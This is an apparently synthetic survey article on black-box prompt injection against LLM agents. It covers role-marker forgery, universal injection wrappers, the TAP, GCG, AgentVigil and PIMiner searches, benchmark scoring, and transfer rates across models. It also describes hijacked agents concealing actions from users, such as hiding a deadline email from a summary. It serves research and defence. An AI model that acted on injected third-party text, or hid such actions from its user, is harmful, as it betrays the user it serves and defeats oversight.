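# Black-box prompt injection against LLM agents: how attacks transfer between models and frameworks

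## What an outside attacker can see of an AI agent

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that software runs in a loop so that it can call tools (such as a mail client, web browser or command line) and continue with the results. The agent framework, which some papers call a scaffold or harness, is everything around the model, including the system prompt, tool definitions, memory, the loop itself and permission checks. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that the model will process, and the model follows them although its user did not ask it to.

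In indirect prompt injection, the attacker never talks to the agent, but places instructions in an email, a web page or a code repository that the agent later retrieves during ordinary work. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of the technique. One of its demonstrations used two pieces of text, one in the middle of a Wikipedia article and the other returned by a particular search query.

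The person who plants such a text is usually an outsider who lacks access to the model's weights and often to much else. Researchers call this person a black-box attacker, but they use the term for attackers who know very different amounts about the agent.

### One loop, one sequence of text

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the usual agent design, ReAct, which alternates reasoning, action and observation. The framework gives the model a system message that sets its role and lists its tools, followed by the user's task. The model writes some reasoning and a tool call with arguments. The framework executes the call, appends the result to the conversation and runs the model again. This repeats until the task is complete or some stopping condition applies.

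An agent framework keeps the system message, the user's request and the tool results as separate items, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens (words and word fragments). A chat template, a formatting rule specific to each model, produces this sequence and puts a special marker in front of each part to label it as system, user or tool. Hofer and colleagues point out that only those markers distinguish an instruction from the user from a sentence in a stranger's email. The same attention mechanism processes both. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, compares the flaw to SQL injection, an attack in which a database executes user input as part of a command.

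Role markers are a weak barrier, partly because an attacker can try to type them. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public contest in which the top-ranked teams often put imitation role markers in their emails to make the model treat the text that followed as a new user turn. The organisers stripped out such markers in the contest's second phase.

Stripping forged role markers probably isn't enough to prevent these attacks, though. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examines how models internally represent who is speaking. The experiments wrap identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers, then use probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations, to detect which marker was present. Since the passage is the same every time, the probes can only pick up the effect of the marker. When the marker and the writing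 style suggest different roles, style has the stronger effect, so the model represents text that sounds like a user much as it represents user text, whatever the marker. Position in the input and explicit statements about who is speaking have a similar effect. If this holds across models, an attacker can gain some of the user's authority without forging a marker.

### From the inbox to an unauthorised action

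The LLMail-Inject contest is a good case to follow from start to finish because it scored every stage of an attack. It ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025 and simulated an email assistant on two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini. Attackers could act on the assistant only by sending it an email.

In the harder levels, the user asks the assistant a question about a named project. A retriever searches the mailbox and returns the ten most relevant messages, so the attacker's email must rank among those ten. Some teams wrote their subject lines to help it do so. The framework then places the ten emails in the model's input together with the user's question. Depending on the level, a text classifier, a second LLM acting as judge, or a probe on the model's activations inspects this material for attacks. If the email passes, the model must then call the mail-sending tool with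 the correct recipient and content. In the hardest level, the content must include a profit forecast that appears only in another email in the mailbox, the kind of information an outsider would want to get through an agent.

Most attempts failed somewhere along this chain. Of 208,095 distinct prompts, about 29,000 triggered the right tool call and about 3,000 did so while also evading the defence. Systems outside contests have also been vulnerable to this route. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite CVE-2025-32711, a vulnerability notice that Microsoft issued for an injection delivered by email.

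An injection can do more than make an agent send mail to a stranger. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), it can change which tool the model selects, which values it passes to the tool, or how it interprets results it already has. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an email example that combines these effects. A user asks for urgent messages, and a spoofed marketing email in the results induces the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees no hint that anything is missing.

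### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in purpose and sometimes in who the attacker is, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the attacker is typically the user, who types directly into the model to get output that its developer trained it to refuse. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is also the user, but the aim is to override the application developer's instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the harmful text arrives in third-party content. These categories partly overlap. NIST classes jailbreaks as one kind of "direct prompting attack" and notes that an injection can carry a jailbreak. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses "agent hijacking" for indirect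 injection that makes an agent take harmful actions.

For an outside attacker, the more useful distinction in NIST's taxonomy is between query access, the ability to send inputs to the system, and resource control, the ability to modify a document or page that the system will later ingest. A jailbreaker has query access and gets an answer after every try. Someone who plants text on a web page has resource control but may have no query access. If the injection is meant to make the agent email the attacker, an email shows that it worked, but if none arrives, the attacker can't tell whether the agent refused or never opened the page.

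### What the attacker writes and what stays hidden

Hofer and colleagues write the agent's input as

$$x = C(x_{\text{fixed}}, x_{\text{adv}})$$

where $x_{\text{fixed}}$ contains the system prompt, the user's request and the tool definitions, $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's text, and $C$ is the composition function, which embeds that text in a retrieved email or document within the agent's context. The attacker controls $x_{\text{adv}}$. A complete outsider cannot see $x_{\text{fixed}}$ and knows $C$ only in part: whoever plants text in a web page knows the rest of the page, but not what else the agent has read or how the framework formats it. *TopicAttack* (2025) assumes an attacker in just this position, who knows the benign content around the injection and nothing of the model, the system prompt or the user's request.

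Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights and $y^*$ for the output the attacker wants. The ideal injection is then the text $x_{\text{adv}}$ that maximises $P_\theta(y^* \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}, x_{\text{adv}}))$. Calculating that directly takes both $\theta$ and $x_{\text{fixed}}$. An attacker who doesn't know the user's task can look instead for a single text that does well over $k$ plausible situations:

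$$\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} P_\theta\left(y^{*(i)} \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}^{(i)}, x_{\text{adv}})\right)$$

The result is a task-universal injection, one text meant to work whatever the user has asked for. Hofer and colleagues offer a partial explanation of how such a text can exist when agents differ so much: the tool names, argument formats and data are already in $x_{\text{fixed}}$, so the injection only has to steer the model towards using them. LLMail-Inject is consistent with this explanation. The organisers kept the names of the tool and its arguments secret and added a random suffix to the tool's name so that nobody could guess it. Emails still succeeded without naming the tool, because its definition was already in the model's context.

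### Four kinds of knowledge behind one label

Publications define "black-box" differently. NIST uses the term to mean minimal knowledge of the system under attack. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for access to a model's inputs and outputs. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) classifies an attacker who can see the responses as grey-box and reserves black-box for one who can only send input. The label alone would mislead a reader about *On Task, Off Track* (2026), which calls its setting black-box but discloses that the generator writing its injections receives the user's request, the tool descriptions, an accepted answer and the criteria for validating the result.

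It is clearer to ask about four things separately:

- **The model.** An attacker may hold the weights, may know only the name, or may know neither.
- **The framework.** This covers the system prompt, the tool names and argument formats, and the way tool results enter the conversation.
- **The user's task.** Instance knowledge means knowing the particular request and data the agent is working with when it reads the injection.
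- **Feedback from trials.** After an attempt the attacker may see the agent's full response, a bare pass or fail, or nothing.

An outside attacker may know some parts of an agent but not others. The prompts of an open-source coding framework are public, even when nobody outside a company that uses it knows which model the company runs it with. LLMail-Inject participants knew the user's request and how each defence worked, and learned after each submission which objectives it had met, but never saw the model's output.

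Feedback lets an attacker improve a text by trial and error. An attacker without access to the victim can get feedback from a surrogate, an agent the attacker runs privately as a stand-in. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a surrogate in PackHallu, the method they present in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*. PackHallu plants text in the shared rule files that developers download to guide coding agents, so that the agent imports a package the attacker has chosen.

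| Study | Model | Framework | User's task | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofer and colleagues, black-box attack (June 2026) | Query access, no weights | Full knowledge, including prompt templates and tool schemas | Exact task in one variant, only representative tasks in the other | Target's response, its tool calls and a score |
| Dziemian and colleagues, Indirect Prompt Injection Arena (March 2026) | Query access under anonymised names | The conversation so far and the tools used in it, without full tool definitions | Full knowledge, including the exact target action | Target's response, live |
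| Wang and colleagues, PackHallu (October 2026) | None | None | None | Surrogate agent only |

Hofer and colleagues deliberately assume the attacker knows the agent's framework, following Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should withstand an enemy who knows its design. Dziemian and colleagues say their contest gave attackers more than they would normally have, so they treat its results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. That seems right for attackers' knowledge but is less clear for their skill, since an average over all attempts includes beginners' failed drafts, and a small number of participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes.

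The PackHallu row records what the threat model assumes, but in the paper's main experiments the surrogate and the victim share both framework and model, so those results don't test an attacker who knows neither. Separate transfer experiments address that case. A rule file is also an unusually favourable place for an injection, because the agent loads it as guidance to follow, and it shouldn't treat an incoming email that way.

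### How AgentDojo scores an attack

Hofer and colleagues and CAISI both ran their tests in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle untrusted data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has working tools that can change its state, such as an inbox or an account balance.

A user task is a legitimate request, such as counting the day's appointments. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as having a security code emailed to an outside address. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The workspace environment has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which make 240 pairs. In the 2024 paper, the four environments have 97 user tasks and 629 pairs in total. Hofer and colleagues put the later total at over 900 pairs and selected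 80 for their study.

The attacker's text goes into placeholders in the environment's data where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. After the run, fixed code checks the environment's state to determine whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using an LLM as judge because an injection that can hijack the agent might hijack the judge too.

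Each AgentDojo user task comes with a reference list of the tool calls that solve it, which the benchmark uses to put injections where the agent will look. Its attack scores therefore leave out the chance that the agent never finds the injected text, which the harder LLMail-Inject levels include. AgentDojo also measures how many user tasks the agent completes when it is not under attack. A low attack score is hard to interpret without that number, because a weak agent may follow the injection but fail to complete the attacker's task.

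### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Studies define both "attempt" and "what the attacker wanted" differently. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful whether or not the user would notice it. Most of the Arena's scenarios also require the agent's final answer to conceal the attack, and an LLM judge scores the concealment. Wang and colleagues report one rate for generated code that imports the malicious package and a stricter one for code that also runs and triggers it. They calculate both rates only over tasks where the agent would have imported the genuine package without the attack. For the stricter rate, the agent must also have produced working code without the attack.

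The denominator can matter even more. Suppose an evaluator tries an injection 20 times on each of 10 tasks and records 10 successes. Counted per attempt, the ASR is 10 out of 200, or 5%. Counted per task, with one success enough to call a task compromised, it can range from 10%, if all the successes came on one task, to 100%, if each came on a different task.

Real results show the same spread. The best attack by Hofer and colleagues on GPT-5 succeeded in 4.7% of runs, but it succeeded at least once on 30% of task pairs across four independent optimisation runs. In the Arena, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts but in 13 of 37 scenarios. These two pairs of figures aren't comparable, because Hofer and colleagues ran each finished injection six times, whereas an Arena attempt could be any new text a participant tried.

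If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts would be $1-(1-p)^N$, or about 72% for 25 attempts at 5% each. CAISI ran five injection tasks against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found an average success rate of 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If each attempt had a 57% chance on every task, 25 attempts would have succeeded almost every time. Injections must therefore have kept failing on some tasks almost regardless of repetition and succeeded easily on others, so the average describes neither group well. The rate after many attempts matters more when an attacker can email an inbox repeatedly, and the single-attempt rate matters more when a poisoned document may be read only once.

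The transfer rate is the share of injections successful on a source system that also succeed on a target system. Suppose an attacker writes 100 injections, 40 work on the source, and 10 of those 40 also work on the target. The transfer rate is 25%. If 2 of the 60 that failed on the source would have worked on the target, the target's attack success rate (ASR) over all 100 is 12%. Transfer studies generally start from injections that have already succeeded somewhere, so their percentages run higher than an ordinary ASR and aren't directly comparable to it.

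A transfer rate should be compared with the rate at which the same attacks succeed again on the source, rather than with 100%, because agents are not deterministic and an injection that worked once may fail when rerun on the same system. If 40 injections worked on the source but only 30 work there a second time, then 10 successes on the target are a third of the source's repeat successes. Dziemian and colleagues reran their collected attacks on the source models as well as on the others, which makes this comparison possible.

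## How injections are built without access to the target's design

An attacker can't tell by reading an injection whether an agent will follow it, so they have to test drafts and learn from the results. Published methods differ mainly in what they test the drafts on and how much feedback they need. Some need the victim's full response to every draft, while others need only a yes or no. An attacker who can't query the victim at all has to test drafts on a surrogate or start from strategies that worked on other agents.

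The oldest method is to write injections by hand. In contests such as LLMail-Inject and the Arena, participants wrote a text, looked at the outcome and revised it. This takes no special software, and people can work from very little feedback because they already have ideas about what might sway a model. However, it is slow, and the results depend heavily on who is trying. Several automated methods start from prompts that people wrote, and much of their success comes from those prompts.

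### TAP: one model writes, another scores

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) automates the cycle of drafting and revising. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, designed it for jailbreaks. It uses three language models: the target, an attacker model that writes the drafts, and an evaluator model that judges them. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes several variations of each surviving draft, with the earlier attempts in view.
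2. The evaluator discards the variations that look unlikely to work, before they cost a query.
3. The target receives the remaining ones, and the evaluator scores its responses. If one of them is a success, the search ends.
4. Otherwise the highest-scoring drafts go into the next round and the search drops the rest.

TAP's predecessor, PAIR, follows a single chain of revisions, which can get stuck on a bad idea. TAP branches to avoid this. When Mehrotra and colleagues limited the attacker model to one variation per round, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12% of the full method's, but the search needed nearly twice as many queries. The full method jailbroke GPT-4 on 90% of prompts, with an average of 28.8 queries each.

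Those figures are for jailbreaks, which need only the right words in the answer. An injection against an agent must make it call a particular tool with the right arguments, and most early drafts fail. If the evaluator reported only success or failure, the attacker model would have almost no information for improving them. Hofer and colleagues therefore adapted TAP so that the evaluator scores the agent's first response from 1 to 10 and gives credit for partial progress, such as calling the right tool with a wrong argument. The attacker model receives the score, the agent's full text and its tool calls. It also starts with a list of known types of attack strategy.

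Hofer and colleagues left out the step of pruning drafts before querying the target, which they found ineffective for injections. Their search starts with three drafts and goes at most five levels deep. It keeps at most eight drafts per level and writes three variations of each, so no level can add more than 24 drafts.

### GCG: replacing tokens by gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) builds an injection by searching over tokens, without using a model to write it. The attacker has the target's weights, chooses a reply $y^*$, and looks for the tokens that make the model most likely to produce it. Tokens are discrete, so the attacker can't adjust one slightly and see what changes. GCG instead represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. The gradient of the log-probability of $y^*$ with respect to these vectors estimates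 which replacements would raise it most. GCG tests a batch of those replacements, keeps the best one, and repeats.

In Hofer and colleagues' version, the attacker's goal is a fixed, plain sentence, and GCG optimises 15 tokens before it and 15 after it. A run has 800 steps with 256 candidates each, or about 205,000 candidate texts. For $y^*$ they used a sentence in which the agent agrees to do what the attacker wants. The exact tool call, which is long and breaks if one character is misplaced, did worse as $y^*$ in a smaller test on Qwen3-4B (about 5% against 13%).

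GCG mostly produces strings of unrelated word fragments around the goal, whereas TAP produces readable prose. GCG also can't run against a hosted model whose weights are secret, so the attacker has to optimise the text on an open model and hope that it transfers. It almost never transferred to GPT-5.

### TAP and GCG on the same 80 tasks

For their comparison, Hofer and colleagues took five user tasks and four injection tasks from each of AgentDojo's four environments, which gives 80 pairs. They targeted two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, and GPT-5 with medium reasoning. TAP's evaluator was GPT-5-mini throughout. They ran four independent searches for each setting.

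Both methods had a single-task and a task-universal version. The task-universal search produces a wrapper, which is text placed before and after the attacker's goal that can be reused with any goal.

| Attack success rate | Qwen3-4B, single-task | Qwen3-4B, universal | GPT-5, single-task | GPT-5, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, GPT-5 as attacker model | 44.6% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| TAP, GPT-5-mini as attacker model | 36.6% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
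| GCG | 23.0% | 24.1% | under 1%, transferred | under 1%, transferred |

TAP, using GPT-5 to write the injections, succeeded on Qwen3-4B nearly twice as often as GCG, even though GCG had access to the model's weights. Gemma3-4B has no TAP result because no available serving software supported tool calls for it. Gemma resisted GCG better than Qwen did, but it also completed fewer ordinary user tasks, so some of its resistance may be an inability to carry out tasks.

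Black-box search does not always beat white-box search. TAP beat GCG in both versions only when a frontier model wrote the injections. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker model, universal TAP did less than half as well on Qwen3-4B as universal GCG.

Universal TAP broke 30% of task pairs on GPT-5 at least once, despite a success rate of only 4.7%. The single-task version had nearly the same success rate but broke only about 14% of pairs. It broke a few tasks fairly reliably, while the universal wrappers rarely succeeded on any one task but broke more tasks overall. The universal version is therefore more useful to an attacker who can send several different texts. Many attacks on GPT-5 failed because the model asked for more details instead of acting, and nobody was there to answer on the attacker's behalf.

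Hofer and colleagues ran a variant of GCG that proposes replacement tokens at random instead of using gradients, with everything else unchanged. On the Slack and workspace tasks with Qwen3-4B, random proposals succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient-guided ones about 25%. Random proposals also succeeded at least once on more of the task pairs, about 67% compared with 50%. The gradient apparently provides very little information about which token will help, at least for this small model and this amount of computing.

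An outsider still can't use GCG, because even the random variant ranks its candidates by the probability that the model assigns to $y^*$, and an agent that returns only text doesn't reveal that probability. The result does suggest that an attacker loses less than expected by not having the weights. GCG is also slow, taking about 21.9 hours for a universal run on a data-centre GPU, compared with 2.4 hours for universal TAP.

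### Why universal search needs a strong attacker model

Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacker model improved single-task TAP on Qwen3-4B by a factor of 1.2. It improved universal TAP on Qwen3-4B by a factor of 4.2, from 10.7% to 45.2%, and universal TAP on GPT-5 by a factor of nearly 12, though from a base of only 0.4%.

In single-task search, the attacker model is given the user's request, the tool output around the injection and the goal, and can fit its text to all three. If a draft fails, the agent's reply often shows why. In universal search, the attacker model writes for goals that vary between cases, and its feedback is the average score and success rate over a set of training tasks. An edit that helps on one task may make the injection less effective on five others, and the average doesn't show which, so the model has to infer what the tasks have in common. Hofer and colleagues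 conclude that GPT-5-mini settled on narrow solutions that worked for individual tasks but didn't transfer.

Skill may not fully explain the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, because attacker models sometimes refuse to write attacks. In early runs with GPT-5-mini, about 47% of outcomes were empty or contained a refusal instead of an injection. Some refusals were properly formatted injections that warned the target not to trust them. Changes to the prompt and scoring reduced the share of empty outcomes and refusals to about 23%. GPT-5 refused less often, and the experiments don't separate the effect of refusals from that of skill.

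The evaluator, GPT-5-mini, was also a weak point. It labelled every working attack a success, but it did the same for many that had failed. AgentDojo's check of the environment confirmed 52.3% of the successes it reported against Qwen3-4B and only 29.4% of those against GPT-5. TAP stops once the evaluator's score is high enough, so some searches must have stopped with an injection that didn't work. A better evaluator would probably raise TAP's success rates, so the 4.7% on GPT-5 probably understates what this kind of search could achieve.

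### A kind of work the search had never seen

A universal injection has to work on tasks that were not used in the search. Hofer and colleagues trained the wrappers on three user tasks and two injection tasks from each of the Workspace, Banking and Slack environments, 18 pairs in all, and left out the Travel environment.

Universal TAP's success rate on Qwen3-4B fell only slightly when the attack moved to Travel. The rate on Travel averaged about 21% across Qwen3-4B and GPT-5, and since it was zero on GPT-5, it must have been around 42% on Qwen3-4B. The success rate of GCG's wrappers fell more on unfamiliar tasks.

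On GPT-5, the wrappers remained effective, and sometimes improved, on new combinations of tasks within the three familiar environments, but their success rate dropped to 0% in Travel. Hofer and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the search had found wrappers that work across tasks but only in certain kinds of environment.

That reading is plausible, but Travel may simply be harder to attack. Stating the attacker's goal as a plain instruction, with no optimisation, succeeded about 25% of the time in Slack and 20% in banking but almost never in Travel. It also almost never worked in the workspace environment, which was part of the training set. With only one environment held out, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity. There is so far no evidence that a universal injection from TAP works on GPT-5 outside the kinds of work it was developed on.

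### Searching with only success or failure

TAP requires the agent's response, but an outsider may learn only whether the stolen data arrived. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, May 2025) introduced a search method for that situation. The method borrows from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it mutated inputs until something breaks. The attacker must be able to run trial tasks on the agent as an ordinary user would, but sees only whether each attack worked.

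AgentVigil begins with a collection of injection templates from published research, online sources and the researchers' own ideas. It picks a promising one, and a small language model shortens, expands or rephrases it, writes something similar, or merges it with another. AgentVigil then tries the new text on a sample of tasks. The text's score is the share of tasks on which it succeeds, plus a bonus for tasks on which no earlier text had succeeded. The bonus gives the search more graded feedback than yes or no.

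To choose the next text to mutate, AgentVigil uses UCB1, a standard rule for dividing effort between options that look good and options that it has barely tried. In its usual form the rule picks the text $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{s}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is the text's average score, $n_i$ the number of times the search has visited it, $N$ the total number of visits, and $c$ a constant. The second term is large for neglected texts and shrinks with every visit.

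The search ran for ten rounds against each of two agents. It produced three new texts per round against an agent running on o3-mini in AgentDojo, and ten per round against a web agent running on GPT-4o in VWA-adv, a benchmark of attacks on web browsing tasks. The totals were 30 and 100 texts, but the search needed many more agent runs than that because it tried each text on many tasks.

On o3-mini, AgentDojo's handwritten attacks succeeded on 38% of the tasks used in the search. AgentVigil's starting collection succeeded on 63%, and the search raised this to 71%. About three quarters of the improvement over AgentDojo's attacks therefore came from the starting collection.

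The five best texts kept most of their strength on 173 tasks that the search hadn't used. At least one of the five succeeded on 65% of them, against 34% for the handwritten attacks. On other models the results were mixed:

| Target (unseen AgentDojo tasks) | Handwritten attacks | AgentVigil, developed on o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 34% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 19% |
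| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The handwritten attacks worked better on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Results for the web agents were similarly split. On unseen tasks, texts developed on GPT-4o succeeded 67% of the time against an experimental version of Gemini 2 Flash, compared with 50% for the handwritten ones, but only 42% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 51%. For GPT-4o on the tasks used in the search, the paper reports 70% in the text but 60% in the results table. All these models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

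*AutoPI* (2026) later built on the same loop. It also uses the benchmark's success check as its signal, and adds a judge model that diagnoses why an attempt failed. *AutoPI* searches a taxonomy of known techniques separately for each pair of user task and attacker's goal, and by default stops at the first success.

### Working on a surrogate

All the searches described so far, except transferred GCG, query the target system. An attacker who can't query the target can run the search on a surrogate instead, as PackHallu does. If the surrogate has open weights, the attacker can also examine its internal activations. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, from September 2025, describes a method that uses them and never queries the target. The method was tested on direct injection into chat models without tools, so its success rates don't carry over to agents,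 but it shows how much a surrogate can contribute.

The researchers took successful prompts from Tensor Trust, an online game in which people attack and defend prompts, and cut them into opening, middle and closing parts. They recombined the parts into 20,000 test inputs and ran them on Qwen2.5-7B. For each input, they recorded the model's internal activations and whether the attack worked, then trained a small classifier on these records.

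The classifier yields an "energy" $E(X)$ for any prompt $X$, which is meant to be lower for stronger attacks. The search then changes one token at a time. It picks a position $i$ at random, and BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, proposes a replacement, which gives a new prompt $X'$. The search accepts the change with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{e^{-E(X')}\, p(X_i \mid X_{/i})}{e^{-E(X)}\, p(X'_i \mid X_{/i})}\right)$$

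where $p(\cdot \mid X_{/i})$ is the probability BERT assigns to a token given the rest of the prompt. A change that lowers the energy is more likely to get through. The two BERT terms correct for the fact that BERT proposes common words more often. Because BERT only suggests words that fit, the results stay fairly readable.

The energy formula combines the classifier's outputs for success and failure, so it doesn't guarantee that low energy means a strong attack. The evidence for that link is an observed correlation of −0.979 between energy and success rate across groups of starting prompts.

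The optimised prompts succeeded 49.6% of the time on average across five models, including the surrogate, and 44.1% across the other four. The starting prompts, which the researchers made by recombining human-written ones, already averaged 44.6% and 41.3%. Optimisation therefore added only 2.8 percentage points on models other than the surrogate. On GPT-4o-mini, the only closed model tested, it added nothing (23.2% before and after).

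The method did better on two tasks absent from the classifier's training data, raising the average from 20.7% to 36.6%. A separate set of expert-written prompts reached 32.5% on the same tasks without any search. With only two tasks, I would not put much weight on the difference.

### Reusing a library of strategies

TAP and GCG start from scratch for every new search. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is why such methods lag behind attackers trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which improve over thousands of attempts. The paper's system, PIMiner, from August 2026, keeps what it learns in a library of written strategy files. Each file describes one strategy and lists the models and tasks it has worked on, the conditions under which it failed, and examples.

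For each new case, PIMiner uses a router model to select the three most relevant files. An attacker model, Claude Opus 4.7 by default, then writes an injection and revises it based on the result, for at most ten attempts. After a batch of cases, another model reviews the successes and failures and updates the library.

Wang, Yin and colleagues built the library on 20 AgentDojo cases and 20 from the Arena, using four target models: GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The library began empty and ended with seven strategies, two of which account for about 80% of the recorded examples. They then froze it and tested PIMiner on other cases from the same two benchmarks. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

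| Target model | Used to build the library | Arena (21 cases) | AgentDojo (30 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 81.0% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 42.9% | 40.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also new to the system, was the weakest target on AgentDojo at 93.3%. Of the five new targets, it is the only one released in 2026. The test sets are small, and each figure for Claude Opus 4.5 represents a single successful case.

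These results show that strategies can transfer to models that weren't used to build the library, but the attacker still had a lot of information about the target. PIMiner receives the model's name, the user's request and the content around the injection. After each attempt, it also receives the agent's final output and whether the attack worked. It keeps notes on earlier cases against the same target, so it has much more information about that model by the later cases.

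An ablation on four of the new targets gives a rough measure of how much the stored experience helps. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker model, the library and the notes together raised the average success rate by 19.8% over an attacker that kept a record of only its attempts on the current case. The library's strategy files also raised the success rate of PAIR, a different method, from 14% to 52% in the Arena cases, with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the attacks and GPT-4o-mini as the target.

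PIMiner looks far stronger than plain search on InjecAgent, an older benchmark for agents that use tools. Against GPT-5-nano, it succeeded on every case, while TAP succeeded on 8% and PAIR on 1%. But the TAP and PAIR figures come from an earlier paper, and Hofer and colleagues' results show that success depends heavily on the attacker model, so PIMiner's library may not explain the whole difference. Two RL-trained attackers did about as well as PIMiner, at 96% and 100%, but such methods can need about 10,000 queries to the target during training. Building PIMiner's library cost about $20 in queries to target models, plus Claude usage that the researchers value at roughly $127.

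Even PIMiner can revise after a failure. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) addresses an attacker who gets one try and no feedback from the target, which is closer to the position of someone who plants a text and leaves. Its system, SAVOR, learns strategies by attacking through one set of tools and then applies them to tools it hasn't seen.

Wang, Yin and colleagues also compare PIMiner with people. Its first attempt succeeded in 28.6% of the Arena cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5, against an average of 1.0% for human attempts in the contest. The comparison favours PIMiner, because it had practised on that model and the human average includes beginners' first drafts. On Claude Opus 4.5, people did better, breaking about a third of the contest's scenarios, though with many more attempts. Ten attempts per case are probably too few to show how vulnerable a strongly resistant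 model is to a persistent attacker.

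## Transfer from one model to another

An attacker who develops an injection on one model may not know which model the victim uses. In published tests, the share of injections that still work on another model ranges from almost none to more than 90%. Some of that variation comes from real differences between attacks and between models, and some from how researchers chose which attacks to rerun.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

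The broadest evidence comes from the Arena, the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026. Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran it over three weeks with sponsorship from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. After the organisers removed duplicates, 271,588 attempts remained, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

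The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that call tools, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operate a graphical interface through screenshots. Each scenario began with a partly finished conversation containing one slot for the attacker's text, and the agent then had one turn to act. In 32 scenarios, an attack had to pass both a programmatic check for the harmful action and an LLM judge's assessment of the agent's final answer. The other nine used only one of these checks.

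Participants chose among 13 models shown under random names, so they could not pick a target by reputation. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% of about 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 1.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% on Kimi K2. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate on every model, so more attempts would probably have produced more successes.

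More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Across the 13 models, attack success had a correlation of −0.31 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. This is not statistically significant with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini.

Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so their rates are limited evidence of how the same models would behave in normal use. Only Kimi K2 ran both ways on the same attacks, which succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without.

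### Rerunning 2,679 successful attacks

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. They ran the resulting 2,679 attacks once each on the 13 contest models, and also on Gemini 3 Pro and on Kimi K2 without reasoning. Models that cannot process images received only 2,449 of them. Transfer depended heavily on which model an attack had originally broken:

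| Attacks that had broken | Number rerun | Success rate on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 109, 163 and 182 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

None of the attacks from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, unless a single success was lost to rounding. At least 95 of them failed on every closed model tested, so Gray Swan considered those safe to publish.

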